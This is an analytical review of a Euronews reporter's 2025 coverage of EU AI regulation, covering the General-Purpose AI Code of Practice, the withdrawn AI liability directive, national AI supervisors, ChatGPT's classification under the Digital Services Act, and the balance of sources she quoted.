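Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The code adds detail that the AI Act leaves out. For example, the Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* notes.

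The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter describes how to write a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

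A company that signs the code and follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission promises such companies less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Kroet wrote that signatories "are expected to be compliant" and that others would face more scrutiny. This made signing sound more valuable than it is, because a company also has to follow the code.

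### Objections and the delayed drafting

In the 10 July article, Kroet summed up the criticism by writing that technology companies, publishers and rights-holders feared the code would violate EU copyright law and restrict innovation. This summary combined two camps that wanted opposite things. Her 12 March article on the third draft, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, had treated them separately.

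Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA told her that the draft's duties on copyright and transparency threatened trade secrets, and that its external risk assessments were burdensome. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, objected that the AI Act does not require outside assessments. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents publishers, thought the draft was too weak. He argued that copyright law requires companies to have lawful access to the content they use. The draft, however, asked AI companies only to make "best efforts" to avoid using content without permission, so a company that tried and failed could still say it had followed the code.

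On 20 February Euronews reported that drafting of the code would be delayed by at least a month because the experts needed more time to incorporate the industry's comments. The trade association BSA (2025) reproduced an extract under Kroet's byline, in which its policy director, Hadrien Valembois, welcomed the extra time but still found the timetable "extremely tight".

The next deadline, 2 May, also passed without a final text. An unnamed AI Office official told Kroet that participants had asked for longer consultations, she reported on 8 May in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*. The delay left companies less time to prepare and gave lobbyists longer to change the text. Kroet cited a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which argued that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting.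 The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity.

The US government had written to the Commission in April to oppose the code. But the official had noticed no change in American companies' attitude since Donald Trump returned to office, and most of the large ones eventually signed.

### Unnamed sources and the two-year pause

Kroet based most of the 10 July article on the code, the AI Act's timetable and the chief executives' request, all of which were public. The article quotes no one by name. Two of its claims came from unnamed sources, and these were the most useful part for a company deciding whether to sign the code.

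One source told Kroet that signatories would not have to comply fully by 2 August. She had been following the issue since 2 July, when she reported in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* that Google had asked a member of commissioner Henna Virkkunen's staff about extra time to comply. A source for that article had also given her the correct publication date for the code.

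The European Commission confirmed the substance of the claim in its questions and answers on the code. It promised that for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith. Fines would start on 2 August 2026. The duties still applied from 2 August 2025, with no formal grace period, as the law firm King & Spalding's *No 'stop the clock' for the EU AI Act* explains. Kroet's wording blurred the difference between leniency for signatories and a grace period. She also left out that models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, which mattered more to most providers.

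Her other claim from an unnamed source was that the Commission might postpone the duties for high-risk systems if the technical standards were late, but leave the rest of the AI Act unchanged. The chief executives, whose companies included ASML, Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, went much further and asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Kroet dated the request to "earlier this week", but it was probably older, because Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025) named ASML and Mistral among those calling for a delay on 3 July, along with Google, Meta and several EU governments.

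The European Commission refused to pause the general-purpose rules. In November 2025 it proposed to start the high-risk rules only when standards and other help were available, as a Commission source had indicated to Kroet. The proposal would delay the rules by at most 16 months for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI built into products such as medical devices.

According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, the latest the proposal allowed: December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow creation of national supervision as reasons for the delay. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI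 Act*, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

The chief executives therefore got half to two-thirds of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. Kroet's source was right about the main change but not about its limits. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff in AI and banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

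### Which companies signed

Kroet ended the 10 July article by asking how many companies would sign and whether they could accept only parts of the code. She reported the answers on 1 August in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, although Mistral had asked for the pause. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright. The Commission's list later grew to 28 companies, plus xAI.

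On 18 July, Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Meta had refused to sign the code. She quoted only Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. *Meta won't sign EU's AI Code, but who will?*, which she wrote with Amandine Hess five days later, was more balanced. It included Kaplan's statement, supportive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and an outside view from Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar of AI ethics.

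Hasselbalch called signing "just a formality", because Meta would still have to obey the law and would need to read the code to understand it. She was right about the legal duties, but signing also brought the promise of a lenient first year. Kroet could have explained this in her 1 August article, but she ended it with the maximum fines and did not mention that the Commission could not impose them for another year.

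### The AI liability directive

Kroet wrote at least four articles in 2025 about the AI liability directive, which the EU never adopted. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to give people harmed by AI similar ways to claim compensation in every member state. The directive would have applied only after harm had occurred, while the AI Act is meant to prevent it. In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

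Kroet's first article, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (12 February), focused on the views of Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament. Voss called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave small companies facing 27 national systems. Kroet also reported that the technology industry thought the revised Product Liability Directive was enough, while consumer groups wanted the new law. She cited a study for the Parliament, which had warned that models such as ChatGPT might fall outside the existing law.

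On 9 April, in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, she reported Virkkunen's answer to members of the Parliament that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each country would have implemented it in its own way. That is a good argument for a regulation, which binds every country directly, but a poor one for having no common rules. The liberal member Svenja Hahn had a stronger objection to the directive, that product-liability and national laws already gave consumers enough ways to claim.

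The headline of the 18 February article, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, was too strong because only the consumer-protection committee had voted. Kroet made clear in the text that another committee led the work. The consumer-protection committee itself considered the liability directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it.

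On 31 July, a spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal to Kroet for *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. The Official Journal published the withdrawal in October. Kroet also reported that Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, was suing the Commission for its documents on the decision. Wölken pointed out that the decision followed a meeting between Ursula von der Leyen and the American vice-president, JD Vance. Kroet attributed the suspicion of a link to him and offered no evidence of her own. According to MLex, a parliamentary committee later voted overwhelmingly against suing over the withdrawal itself, which probably ended the proposal for good.

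### Missing national supervisors

Kroet warned in the spring that many EU countries would miss the August deadline for naming their AI regulators. In *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* (9 May), she reported a Euronews count showing that the choice was still unclear in at least half of EU countries. But an unnamed AI Office official told her that about 95% had settled on a structure and begun appointing authorities. Both could be true, but the count was the better guide, since most countries missed the deadline.

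In the May article, Kroet wrongly gave the GDPR as the legal basis for the AI Act, which is based on the EU treaties.

*German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*, published on 6 August, covered complaints about delays in Germany. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, said companies had nobody to answer their questions about the law. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation VZBV wanted an authority that would act against violations, and her organisation warned that call centres could analyse callers' voices in real time to exploit their weaknesses. Kroet included no reply from the German government. Fuchs had an interest in the outcome because data protection authorities like his were due to supervise some uses of AI.

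Germany gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, as Kroet had expected in May. The financial regulator is responsible for AI in bank lending, according to Taylor Wessing's *German AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act* (2026).

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 22 October, shortly before she left Euronews, Kroet reported in *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules* that OpenAI had passed the threshold for the top tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had declared about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. Services in the top tier have extra transparency duties, pay higher supervisory fees and answer to the Commission. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that an assessment had begun and that the decision would depend on the individual case. Kroet quoted nobody else, so the article included no arguments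 for or against applying the stricter rules.

The figure covered only people who used ChatGPT's search function. Kroet quoted OpenAI's explanation of this, but the headline gave the figure as the number of ChatGPT users. She also wrote that ChatGPT could become the 26th "very large online platform", without mentioning that the law has a separate category for search engines. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that the main legal question was whether a chatbot belonged in that category.

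The Commission took ten months to decide. On 31 August 2026 it classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that OpenAI now has to assess and reduce risks related to illegal content.

### Whose voices appear

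Kroet quoted 20 named people directly in 14 of these articles. The count excludes company statements, unnamed officials and people she only paraphrased. It also excludes the 20 February article on the delayed drafting, which would add at least one more person from industry, Valembois.

| People quoted | Code of practice (7 articles) | AI liability (4) | National supervisors and ChatGPT (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
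| Members of the European Parliament | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Technology companies and their lobby groups | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| European commissioners | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Publishers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital-rights groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scholars of AI ethics | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| National regulators | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coverage was less even than the totals suggest. All the lawmakers quoted were arguing about liability, where Kroet quoted both supporters and opponents of the directive. In the articles on the code, five of the eight people quoted spoke for the technology industry, which was also represented by statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The industry was divided, however, with Kaplan rejecting the code and Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, accepting it with complaints.

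Kroet's articles named only one speaker from consumer groups, Ehrig, although she summarised the groups' views in three of the liability articles. The articles included no safety researchers, which is harder to explain because the Commission said AI safety experts had contributed to the code.

Nobody in the 14 articles mentions catastrophic risk. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, came closest on 12 March, when she regretted that the third draft left providers free to ignore "the most serious fundamental rights risks". Kroet referred to safety only in describing what the code covered. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, companies should consider whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could escape human control. The articles include two lobbyists' explanations of why companies disliked outside risk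 assessments, but not the experts' reasons for wanting them.
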